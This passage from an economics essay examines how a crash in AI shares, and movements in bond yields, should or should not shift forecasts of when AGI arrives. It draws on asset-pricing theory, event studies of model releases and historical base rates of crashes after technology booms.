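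When safe bonds pay more, investors require higher returns from shares, so share prices fall. AI companies' shares fall more than most because so much of their value lies in distant profits. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen (2022), in *A Stock Return Decomposition Using Observables*, put observable changes in bond yields, risk premiums and expected dividends into the present-value formula. They concluded that higher real yields drove the fall in American shares in 2022. Nvidia had lost more than half its value by October of that year. A forecaster who took this as evidence that AI progress was slowing would have lengthened their AGI timeline weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

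Interest rates rose in 2026 too. Investing News Network (2026) reports that long-term US government bond yields reached levels last seen in 2002, and that the Federal Reserve raised its rate for the first time since 2023. Higher rates would lower AI share prices even if forecasts of AI sales stayed the same. Rates can also rise because people expect AGI to make them richer, but the 2026 rise came with persistent inflation, which is a more ordinary explanation.

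Investors can also become less willing to take risks. Someone who fears losing their job may sell shares to have cash, and a fund that has lost money on property may no longer be able to absorb losses on chip shares. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen attribute the market falls during the 2008 banking crisis and the 2020 pandemic to a mixture of lower willingness to take risks and lower expected earnings.

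### Debt and forced selling

Some investors sell because they have to. Suppose a fund holds $200 of AI shares, has borrowed half the money, and has promised its lender that the debt will never exceed half the value of the shares. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, the fund has $180 of shares and $100 of debt. The lender makes a margin call, a demand to bring the debt back within the limit, and the fund has to sell $20 of shares to repay $20 of the debt, whatever its managers think of AI. These sales push the price down further, which can set off margin calls at other funds.

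A company's own debt also magnifies shareholders' losses. If a company that rents out AI chips has assets worth $100 and owes $60, its shares are worth $40. When the assets lose 10 per cent of their value, the company still owes $60, so shareholders bear the whole $10 loss and their shares fall by 25 per cent.

Falling prices may have contributed to a rout in chip shares in July 2026 by prompting investors to sell more. On the 28th, South Korea's Kospi index fell more than 10 per cent, which briefly halted trading. Shares in the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung fell 14.7 and 13.4 per cent that day, according to International Business Times' *Global AI Stock Selloff Deepens as Kospi Plunges Over 10%*. Marija Veitmane, head of equity research at State Street, called the momentum a "spiral", even though she thought demand for AI still looked extremely strong. Showing that investors were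 forced to sell would require data on how much they had borrowed and then repaid, since frightened investors without debts can sell just as quickly.

Lending between AI companies adds another risk. On the same day, The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares had fallen nearly 5 per cent because of uncertainty over $250bn of possible financing for an OpenAI project. A chipmaker that finances a customer could lose both the money and future sales if the customer fails.

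Investors sometimes sell because a company is spending more on AI. Alphabet's shares fell 7 per cent in one day that month, after it disclosed how much cash Google had spent on AI infrastructure in the second quarter. More data centres should bring AGI closer, if they affect its date at all. Anyone who lengthened their timeline because of Alphabet's fall would have updated in the wrong direction.

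### Thinner margins and commoditization

Commoditization means rival products become interchangeable, so customers choose the cheapest and competition pushes prices down towards costs. AI developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose a developer charges $50 per million tokens and spends $40 to supply them. If a rival forces it to cut its price by 10 per cent, its profit per token halves. Customers would have to use twice as much AI for its total profit to recover. If they use 50 per cent more, its profit is still down by a quarter. If r and g stay the same, its share price also falls by a quarter, which is a crash by the usual definition, even though the use of AI is booming.

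Prices of real models differ by much more than 10 per cent. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to finanzen.net's *Aktien von NVIDIA, Micron & Co* (2026). The models are not equally good, so customers may have reason to pay more for difficult work.

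How commoditization should affect timelines depends on why the followers caught up. If they are improving quickly, more companies can build advanced models, and progress no longer depends on one or two of them. But followers also catch up when the leaders slow down, which would be a reason to expect AGI later. A forecaster can distinguish these cases by checking whether the leaders' own test results are still improving as fast as before. If they are, falling prices are neutral or even weak evidence for earlier AGI. Developers with thinner profits will have less to spend on the next model, but this is an effect of the crash on investment rather than evidence about how fast AI was already progressing.

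Spending on data centres can also make technology companies' shares less valuable, even without price competition. Savita Subramanian, Bank of America's head of US equity strategy, thinks these companies are becoming more like manufacturers (Lichtenberg, 2025, *'It's almost tragic'*). They used to need few physical assets and earned high margins, but now they have to keep buying equipment, so she thinks investors should pay less for each dollar of their earnings.

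### Limits on construction

A data centre that is unfinished because it lacks electricity earns nothing. If its owner receives the same profits two years late and investors require a return of 9 per cent a year, those profits are worth 1/1.09² = 84 per cent of what they were. The owner's shares can therefore lose about a sixth of their value even while customers are waiting to buy the computing power.

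Investing News Network reports that new data centres faced a power shortage in 2026, and that data centres' use of electricity and water became a central issue in the US midterm elections. The election results made states and Congress more likely to pass rules that slow construction.

AI shares can fall because new data centres are delayed or blocked. This points to later AGI, because developers would have less compute to train and run their models. But a forecaster can check for these problems directly, by looking up how long a new data centre waits for a grid connection and how many projects local authorities have rejected. A fall in share prices for the same reason then adds little information.

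### Disappointment with AI

Some falls do follow bad news about what AI can do. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which impressed many people less than they had expected. A widely reported MIT survey then found that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Lichtenberg reports that a technology sell-off took $1tn, or roughly 2 per cent, off the value of the S&P 500. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, blamed GPT-5 above all.

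Even this case is ambiguous. The index rose again that Friday, after the chair of the Federal Reserve hinted at lower interest rates, which had nothing to do with GPT-5. The survey measured whether companies had profited from AI, and they can fail to do so even with a very capable model. Forecasters could try GPT-5 and read its test results, so the fall in prices added little to what they knew. In the year from October 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI moved much earlier, so people who had lengthened their timelines because of the sell-off would probably have had to reverse the change.

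Good results can also disappoint investors. Samsung announced excellent earnings in early July 2026, but investors had hoped for even more. The PHLX index of chip shares fell 4.65 per cent on 7 July, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* (2026), though it was still up about 74 per cent for the year. Six days later, SK Hynix shares fell more than 15 per cent after a Korean brokerage forecast a quarterly profit of about $40bn, roughly 8 per cent below what other analysts expected. finanzen.at's *Aktien von NVIDIA und AMD unter Druck* (2026) notes that Nvidia and AMD shares also fell, although neither company makes memory chips, because investors increasingly trade AI companies as a group. It is hard to see a profit forecast of that size as a reason to doubt that AI is improving.

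### Five sell-offs that followed news about AI

Between January 2025 and September 2026, five sell-offs followed a technical advance, a new product or a proposal to slow AI down.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost almost $600bn in value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6m. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips. But developers who can reach the same ability with fewer chips can also reach greater ability with the same number, so the news was a reason to expect AGI sooner. Nvidia's shares set a new record that June.

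In early 2026, investors sold shares in software companies because AI seemed to be getting too good. Anthropic had released Claude Cowork, an agent that can work with the files on a user's computer, and then added tools for legal, sales and marketing work. Investing News Network reports that people feared such agents would take sales from software companies. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite slid through February and March and ended the quarter in a correction, usually a fall of at least 10 per cent, but was back at record highs by May. Cowork can't account for the whole slide, since investors were also worried about geopolitics. But the selling of software shares makes most sense if investors thought AI agents could soon do work that companies pay for, which again points to an earlier date for AGI. In an index that counts software makers as AI companies, this selling would have appeared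 as a fall in AI shares.

Memory-chip makers' shares fell next, in March, after Google Research presented TurboQuant, a way to run AI models with far less memory. One analyst countered that greater efficiency might lower costs and so increase demand in the long run. Nicholas Mersch of Purpose Investments thought the drop was typical of a market that was "so extremely narrative driven". Chip shares then had their best quarter on record.

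Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. A day later, *Otro “momento DeepSeek” puede estar cocinándose y el Nasdaq ya lo descuenta* (Muñoz-Gallego, 2026) reported that the release had revived doubts about AI spending and taken chip shares into a bear market. Between the start of July and the 28th, SK Hynix shares fell 42 per cent and Samsung shares 34 per cent. K3 cannot have caused all of these losses, because chip shares had already fallen sharply on 7 and 13 July, and the worries about Nvidia's financing came later.

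K3 was also an odd reason to sell shares in memory-chip makers. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Matt Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush, argued that a shift to such models would help memory suppliers. Two days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new customers because it already had so many. Several analysts saw an example of the Jevons paradox, in which total use of something rises because each use has become cheaper. SK Hynix's shares recovered in September but fell again in the autumn crash.

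The trigger for the September sell-off was instead a call for slower AI development by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Other heads of AI companies agreed, and AI and chip shares fell around the world. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers warned that the economy would feel the effects if this led to a slowdown and a rethink of AI spending. Some money moved from chip shares into software shares, which investors had fled at the start of the year. Chip shares recovered within about a week, while Meta's new AI assistant was becoming a hit.

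A real slowdown would delay AGI, so this is the only one of the five sell-offs whose trigger clearly pointed to a later date. Forecasters could read Amodei's proposal, though, and judge whether governments and rival companies would act on it. Investors may have come back because they doubted that anyone would act on it, or because they thought developers would keep buying chips anyway, and the recovery in prices is consistent with either explanation.

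The Cowork, DeepSeek, TurboQuant and K3 sell-offs all followed news that AI had become more useful or cheaper to run, so a forecaster who lengthens their AGI timeline after every fall in AI shares will sometimes move it the wrong way. These examples aren't evidence that most falls point to earlier AGI, because they include only sell-offs triggered by AI news and leave out those that began with interest rates or debt.

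### Telling the causes apart

Comparing how far different shares fall can help identify the cause of a crash. Higher interest rates should hurt all companies whose profits lie far in the future, including those that have nothing to do with AI. Software shares should fall further than chip shares if investors expect AI agents to replace software, but chip shares should fall further if investors expect AI to slow down. Figures from outside the stock market help more. If customers are using more AI each month and test scores keep rising, a loss of ability is unlikely to have caused the crash.

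Several causes can also act at once. In July 2026, investors were worried about high expectations, Chinese competition and the financing of data centres, and each worry may have made the others worse. A forecaster then has to divide the fall among several rows of the table below, and may not be able to do so precisely. The middle column covers only the evidence a crash provides, not any delay it causes by discouraging investment.

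| Cause of the fall | What it implies for AGI timelines | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Neutral, unless rates rose because people expect AGI | Bond yields rise, and shares with distant profits fall in every industry |
| Greater risk aversion | Neutral | Risky bonds and unrelated shares fall too, while forecasts of AI sales hold steady |
| Margin calls and forced selling | Neutral | Investors' borrowing drops sharply, and prices often recover once the selling stops |
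| Worries about AI companies' debts | Neutral | Indebted companies' bonds fall with their shares, while their customers keep buying |
| Expectations that were too high | Neutral | Shares fall although sales and profits are still growing quickly |
| Thinner margins and commoditization | Neutral or slightly earlier; later if the leaders have slowed down | Prices per token fall while use rises; the leaders' test results show whether they have slowed |
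| More efficient models | Earlier | Independent tests confirm the same ability with less computing power or memory |
| AI that threatens other companies' products | Earlier | Software shares fall furthest, and customers replace software with AI agents |
| Limits on construction | Later | Projects wait longer for power or permits, while demand for computing exceeds supply |
| A slowdown by developers or governments | Later, if it happens | Developers postpone training runs, or binding rules take effect |
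| Disappointment with AI's abilities | Later | New models fall short of the earlier trend in tests, and customers of all developers cut back their use |

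## What do bond markets add?

Government bonds are easier to interpret than AI shares because they pay fixed amounts. Their prices cannot fall just because one company loses customers to a rival or overspends on data centres. If a bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $74 today, its buyer earns about 3 per cent a year. That return is the bond's yield, and it rises when the price falls. The US government also sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yields are close to real interest rates, which show how much investors value future money compared with money today. AGI ought to change this valuation, whichever company builds it.

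### Why AGI should raise real interest rates

Chow and colleagues published their argument about interest rates in January 2023 and revised it as recently as June 2026. The argument concerns AI that either raises economic growth to 30 per cent a year or more or causes human extinction.

People who expect AI to make them much richer save less and borrow more, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later than it does now. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, because they don't expect to be alive to spend the money. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate. The rate should rise well before the AI arrives. Both expectations raise the rate, whereas their effects on a share price can cancel out.

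Economists call the formula that links the real interest rate (r) to impatience (δ) and growth (g) the Ramsey rule. With the yearly chance of extinction (m) added, it becomes:

r = δ + m + γg

Chow and colleagues include m in δ. The number γ, which is 1 divided by the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. In the standard model it also measures how much they dislike risk. If δ is 1 per cent, γ is 1 and nobody fears extinction, growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. Real rates in Chow and colleagues' data never went above 5 per cent.

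The jump to 31 per cent assumes that everyone is certain. With the same numbers, a one-in-five chance of ten years of 30 per cent growth raises the ten-year rate from 3 per cent to only 5.1 per cent, and a one-in-five chance of extinction within the decade raises it to 5.3 per cent. In either case, the bond's final payment has a one-in-five chance of being worth almost nothing to its owner, so investors pay nearly a fifth less for the bond. That discount adds about two percentage points a year to the rate on a ten-year bond, but only about three-quarters of a point on a 30-year bond.

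At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6 per cent. A year earlier, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-protected bond yielding −2.4 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded from these low rates that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. In an interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin noted that the American rate had risen to 2.75 per cent by 31 March 2026, its highest in 20 to 25 years. He still thought this was far too low for investors to be expecting 30 per cent growth soon, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5 per cent growth.

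What a real rate of 2.75 per cent implies about AI depends on what the rate would be if nobody expected AI to matter. If that baseline were 1.5 per cent, the remaining 1.25 points would correspond to roughly a 31 per cent chance of extinction or extreme abundance within 30 years. If it were 2.75 per cent, the implied chance would be zero. Economists can't estimate the baseline precisely enough to distinguish these cases. _What Next for r*?_ (Rachel, 2025) finds that changes in the supply of and demand for capital lowered real rates in rich countries by about 5 points over half a century. _The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand_ (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) identifies ageing, inequality, foreign demand for American assets and government debt as influences on rates. Real rates are good evidence that most investors aren't confident of transformative AI within ten years, but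 because the baseline is uncertain, they can't show whether investors give it a 5 or a 15 per cent chance.

### Does faster growth really raise interest rates?

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) tests the link between growth and interest rates using professional forecasts from 89 countries. It compares ten-year real rates with the growth that forecasters expected over the same ten years. The real rates come from the yields on inflation-protected bonds where a country had them and, for a larger sample, from the yields on ordinary bonds minus expected inflation. The paper also tries to remove the part of each yield that compensates investors for default risk.

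When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, and by between 0.2 and 1 point depending on the data and the period. The direction fits the theory, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. Higher real rates also tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada.

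This evidence has weaknesses, some of which Chow and colleagues acknowledge. Growth and interest rates change slowly, and the ten-year periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points. Good investment opportunities could also raise both growth and interest rates without anyone deciding to save less. And no country in the sample expected anything like 30 per cent growth. The evidence on extinction is even more indirect. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, which suggests people who expect to die sooner save less.

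Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede a related point, that an extra dollar may remain valuable however rich people become if AI keeps inventing things they badly want. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040 has good reason to save for it. In that case, the prospect of faster growth would not raise real rates, though fear of extinction still would.

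### Can a trader profit from being right?

Chow and colleagues' argument also depends on well-informed investors correcting interest rates that are too low. A trader who expects AGI in ten years could borrow 30-year inflation-protected bonds, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75 to 4.75 per cent, a bond with a single payment at the end would lose 44 per cent of its value, so the trader could profit greatly.

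The main objection is that the price falls only if other investors change their minds. If they do so five years before AGI arrives, the trader has time to enjoy the profit, but if they do so in the final week, the trader will soon be either dead or so rich that the profit hardly matters. Nobody would want to own the bet on the last day, so nobody should pay much for it the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The trader is therefore betting that other investors will come to expect AGI well before it arrives.

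Chow and colleagues also suggest borrowing while real rates are low and spending the money now or giving it to a good cause, which doesn't require anyone else to agree. This can work for one person, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, and moving interest rates would take an enormous amount of borrowing. The world saves roughly a quarter of its output each year, so an extra $100bn of spending by people who expect AGI soon would use up less than half a per cent of those savings.

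Chow and colleagues also address the objection that only a few people may benefit from AI, arguing that wealthy investors have more influence on prices. A rich minority could therefore raise interest rates, but only if many of its members already expected AGI and saved less as a result. Investors who do expect AGI have preferred buying chip shares to betting against bonds. Low real rates are therefore decent evidence about what most wealthy savers expect, but weaker evidence about what the best-informed investors know.

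### What happened to yields when new models came out

Measuring how yields change around AI news avoids having to estimate what interest rates would be without AI. Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The Ramsey rule predicts the opposite if a new model makes people expect AGI sooner.

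Some releases disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted them by how the Metaculus median date for general AI moved from 15 trading days before the release to 15 after. They counted the 17 dates around which it moved earlier as good news about the speed of progress, and the 13 around which it moved later as bad news. Yields fell mainly around the good news and did not rise around the bad news.

Bond yields change for many reasons, and 30 dates is a small sample. So Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real release dates, and checked how often these produced a change as extreme as the real dates did. In a second test they kept the release dates but shifted the series of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table shows the resulting p-values, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value is the probability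 of a result at least this extreme if releases have no effect on yields.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

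Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the fall in yields around good news is significant in three of the four tests, while the fall around all releases is significant in only one. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the Metaculus date moved earlier by a larger amount (p = 0.003), but this pattern disappeared in the longer window.

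The result doesn't depend on any single release, although removing certain pairs or trios of dates makes it statistically insignificant. It also holds at long maturities when the random dates come only from days with other market news, such as Federal Reserve meetings or inflation reports. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi point out that outside experts had early access to some models, so investors may have heard about those models in advance.

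Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 showed no clear response to either kind of release, so someone watching only share prices would have concluded that investors learned little from these models.

### Why would good AI news lower yields?

In the Ramsey rule, a fall in the real rate can mean that people expect slower growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall this way, the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year if γ is 2. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, most of the usual growth in US consumption. Investors would have to believe that better AI will make the country much poorer than it would otherwise be.

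Yields could also fall because investors think an extreme outcome has become less likely, whether extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. A new model might seem more like an ordinary product than people had feared or hoped. To explain the whole fall in yields, the yearly chance of such an outcome would have to drop by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.93 points in total, so it must have started at 2.93 per cent or more. In the formula, a chance that high would by itself exceed the 30-year real rate, which was only 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, even before adding impatience and growth. Ordinary government bonds also gained value relative to inflation-protected ones with the same maturity. A change in the chance of extinction would affect both equally, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

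Other explanations allow investors to expect faster growth. The economist Caleb Maresca's 2026 model (abstract quoted on Marginal Revolution) relies on different people owning shares and safe bonds. If AI enriches shareholders but threatens the wages of people who save in bonds, those savers may expect to be poorer even as the economy booms, so they save more and yields fall. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that a household's share of the AI workforce will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives, and finds that interest rates rise substantially beforehand.

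In Andrews and Farboodi's summary, Ricardo Caballero argues that the gains from an AI boom go mostly to rich households, which save a large part of any extra wealth. Their savings push interest rates down, which supports high share prices and more investment in AI. The same mechanism could make a crash worse, because households that had lost money on shares would save less, and interest rates would rise as share prices fell.

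Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3tn to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points, although elsewhere they put the fall at 101. Using the 70-basis-point estimate, a fall in yields of ten basis points would mean that investors had raised their growth forecast by about 0.014 percentage points. Under the Ramsey rule with γ equal to 2, the same fall would mean that they had cut their forecast by 0.05 points.

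Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against this explanation. The cost of insuring against a US government default over five years barely changed around most releases, even though five-year yields fell. But that insurance pays out only if the government defaults, and bondholders may worry more that it will let inflation reduce the value of its debt.

None of these theories explains why yields didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't very bad. The probability Metaculus forecasters gave to human-level AI by 2040 still rose an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the good news.

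### Open and closed models

The four companies in Andrews and Farboodi's sample mostly keep their models closed, so customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 23 open releases and 24 closed ones. Long-term yields fell by about ten basis points around closed releases and rose by about ten around open ones, so the average for all releases was close to zero. The difference between the two groups was more reliable than the rise around open releases, which in some tests was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

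This makes it harder to infer AGI timelines from bond yields. Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved similarly around open and closed releases, so a change in the expected date can't explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which was the main pattern in Andrews and Farboodi's results.

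One possible explanation is that investors care about who will profit. Profits from a closed model would go to its owner's shareholders, while an open model would spread the gains more widely. That would fit the theories of Maresca and Caballero, in which AI lowers yields because its benefits go to a minority. Björkegren also suggests that companies may borrow to build their own systems around open models, which would raise yields. With so few releases, the difference could also reflect other news on those dates.

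### When a crash means AGI is closer

If Chow and colleagues are right that expecting AGI sooner raises real interest rates, good news about AI can cause a crash in AI shares. Suppose investors require a return of 8 per cent from an AI company and expect its dividends to grow by 4 per cent a year, so its shares cost 25 times next year's dividend. They then come to expect AGI sooner, and real interest rates rise by two points, which raises the return they require to 10 per cent. If competition passes most of the gains to customers and the company's dividends grow only one point faster, the price falls by 20 per cent, to 1/(0.10 − 0.05) = 20 times the dividend.

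The crash happens only if the required return rises by more than expected dividend growth. If dividends grew two points faster, the price would not change, and if they grew three points faster, it would rise by a third. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, make this distinction for shares in general, dividing changes in real rates into changes in expected growth, changes in uncertainty and pure changes in how investors discount the future. Only the last passes fully into the ratio of dividends to share prices.

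Companies that have little to do with AI could lose even more. If a supermarket chain had the same starting price and its growth forecast stayed at 4 per cent, its shares would fall by a third. This explanation becomes less likely if AI shares fall much further than other shares, though it remains possible if most of the AI shares' value depends on profits in the distant future.

There is little evidence that such a crash has ever happened. Between 2022 and 2025, yields fell around the releases of closed models, and Nvidia's shares hardly moved. A forecaster should therefore consider this explanation only if real yields rose during the crash, and then check whether they rose for a more ordinary reason.

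### Finding out why yields rose

The easiest alternative to check is inflation. The gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected bonds is roughly the inflation that investors expect, so it should widen if they fear inflation. Inflation-protected yields may rise too, because investors expect the central bank to respond, so a rise in those yields alone doesn't show that people expect faster growth.

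Looking at which years' real rates have risen helps to identify monetary tightening. A central bank mainly affects real rates over the next few years, until prices and wages have adjusted. We can estimate the rates for later years by comparing bonds of different maturities. If the ten-year real rate is 2 per cent and the 20-year rate is 3 per cent, the implied rate for the second decade is about 4 per cent a year. If investors expected AGI to bring rapid growth in the late 2030s, real rates for those years should rise most, while next year's rate should change little.

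A higher risk premium, the extra return investors want for lending to a government for decades, can also raise real rates for distant years, and it is harder to rule out. Miller, Paron and Wachter (2025), in *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates*, attribute the long fall in yields before the pandemic to lower inflation and default risk, and find signs that default risk may have returned since. Comparing countries can help distinguish these explanations, because AI-driven growth should raise real rates in most rich countries, while worries about American debt should affect the United States most.

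Borrowing by AI companies could also raise interest rates. Halperin thinks it is probably already doing so, and mentions a Meta bond of about $27bn. Higher rates would then reflect companies' current spending on data centres rather than a belief among savers that AGI is near.

| Why yields rose | Inflation-protected yields | Gap between ordinary and protected yields | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
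| Expected growth from AI | Rise most for the years in which investors expect the growth | Little change | Long-run growth forecasts rise in several countries |
| Expected inflation | Rise only if investors expect the central bank to respond | Widens | Surveys show higher inflation forecasts |
| Monetary tightening | Rise most over the next few years | Steady or narrower | The central bank raises rates or signals that it will |
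| Higher risk premium on long bonds | Rise for distant years | Widens if the worry is future inflation | Growth forecasts stay flat, and insurance against default may cost more |
| Borrowing for data centres | Rise while the borrowing lasts | Little change | Technology companies sell unusually large amounts of debt |

Falling bond yields don't rule out good news about AI. In an ordinary panic, investors sell shares and buy government bonds, so share prices and yields fall together. The same could happen in Maresca's 2026 model, where the prospect of AGI makes shares riskier and safe bonds more attractive. Economists' growth forecasts would help distinguish the two cases. If investors are worried about a recession, forecasts for the next year or two should fall. If they expect AGI, long-run forecasts should rise.

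## How often do shares crash in technologies that succeed?

Forecasters can rarely be sure why AI shares fell, but they can check how often shares crash while a technology is doing well. If most successful technologies went through a crash, a crash in AI shares is weak evidence that AI will disappoint. But successful technologies are much easier to count than failed ones.

### Crashes after a boom

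Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, searched American data since 1928 for industries whose shares had returned at least 100 per cent in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 such run-ups. In 21 of them (53 per cent), the industry's shares crashed, falling by at least 40 per cent at some point in the next two years. The normal chance of such a fall in a two-year period was 14 per cent. Abroad, 53 of 107 run-ups ended in a crash, compared with a normal rate of 24 per cent. With both thresholds raised to 150, only 15 American run-ups remained, and 80 per cent of those ended in a crash.

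A fall of 20 per cent is enough to count as an AI market crash. Of the 19 American industries that avoided a 40 per cent fall, ten still fell by at least 20 per cent. By the 20 per cent threshold, 31 of the 40 run-ups, or 78 per cent, were followed by a crash within two years.

Many of these industries, such as textiles and restaurants, had little to do with new technology. Sixteen of the run-ups were in cars, chemicals, electrical equipment, utilities, aircraft, pharmaceuticals, computer hardware, software, electronics and measuring instruments. All of these industries went on to thrive, but shares fell by at least 40 per cent after eight of the run-ups and by at least 20 per cent after twelve. Software shares had three run-ups and fell by at least 40 per cent only after the last, in 1999. Aircraft shares did not fall that far after any of their four. Four of the eight large crashes followed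 the boom of the late 1920s and the other four followed that of the late 1990s, so they are not independent evidence.

The run-ups that ended in a crash differed from the others mainly in how the shares had traded. Prices had become more volatile and had risen fastest towards the end, and young companies' shares had done better than older companies'. Before the crashes, an average of 34 per cent of companies in the industry had issued new shares in the past year, compared with 22 per cent in the other run-ups. Sales growth did not help predict American crashes. This fits the idea that crashes have more to do with investors' enthusiasm than with whether the products work, but 40 cases are too few to be confident. Under the strictest correction for testing many characteristics, none of these differences is significant at the 5 per cent level, though several also preceded crashes abroad.

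In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues tested whether the shares of companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 rose rapidly and then fell. They found this pattern in about 73 per cent of cases, according to Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights*, and it was stronger for better-known innovations.

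If AI shares had a three-in-four chance of crashing even with AGI near, the likelihood ratio would be at least 0.75, because the chance of a crash with AGI far off cannot exceed 1.

### Can success itself cause a crash?

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which shares can crash because a technology is succeeding. In the model, nobody knows at first whether the new technology would make the economy more or less productive. A few small companies try it, and everyone learns from their results. If the expected gain becomes large enough to justify the cost and risk of switching, the whole economy adopts the technology and cannot go back.

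While only a few companies use the technology, its failure would cost an investor with a diversified portfolio very little. As widespread adoption approaches, a failure would make almost everyone poorer. The shares would then lose value just when people most needed the money, so investors require a higher return to hold them. Good results therefore push the share price up by raising expected profits, but they also push it down by making adoption more likely, which raises the required return. In the model, the first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later.

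The formula P = D/(r − g) shows how this could produce a crash. With a dividend (D) of $4, a required return (r) of 8 per cent and expected growth (g) of 4 per cent, a share costs $100. Good results raise expected growth to 5 per cent, and the price rises to $133. When adoption then becomes likely, investors require a return of 10 per cent, and the price falls 40 per cent to $80, even though all the news about the technology has been good.

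Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, show how large the effect can be in the model itself. They compare the share price if the economy adopts the technology immediately with the price if it never does:

ln(P_never/P_now) = γA²σ²

Here γ measures investors' dislike of risk, and σ measures their uncertainty about how much the technology will add to productivity each year. A is slightly less than the number of years left in the model, because productivity takes time to adjust. If γ is 4, A is 17 and σ is 2 percentage points, immediate adoption makes the shares 37 per cent cheaper. If σ is 1 percentage point instead, they are 11 per cent cheaper.

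Pástor and Veronesi see this pattern in the dot-com crash. By the time Nasdaq shares reached their low in 2002, they were twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market as in 1997. American productivity growth then accelerated. If AI shares crashed for the same reason, the crash would suggest that widespread use of AI was close, and the likelihood ratio would be above 1.

Gutierrez and Ready doubt that the model can explain crashes. With Pástor and Veronesi's own baseline numbers, it produces one only if the economy must decide on a fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, so the required return jumps. If people can adopt the technology whenever they like, each piece of good news only brings the expected adoption date a little closer. The required return then rises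 gradually, growing profits more than offset it, and the share price keeps climbing. Pástor and Veronesi studied this more realistic version, but they reported only the ratio of prices to companies' book value, which rises and falls even though the price doesn't fall. Gutierrez and Ready found exceptions only under assumptions they consider implausible.

In the model, share prices also have to fall while profits are still improving. But during the dot-com crash, both actual and forecast profitability fell at the companies with the most expensive Nasdaq shares. Gutierrez and Ready's data on AI companies end in December 2025, when prices and profitability were still rising together. If AI shares fell while AI profits and use kept growing, a forecaster could take the model more seriously, but higher interest rates or nervous investors would produce the same combination.

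### British railways in the 1840s

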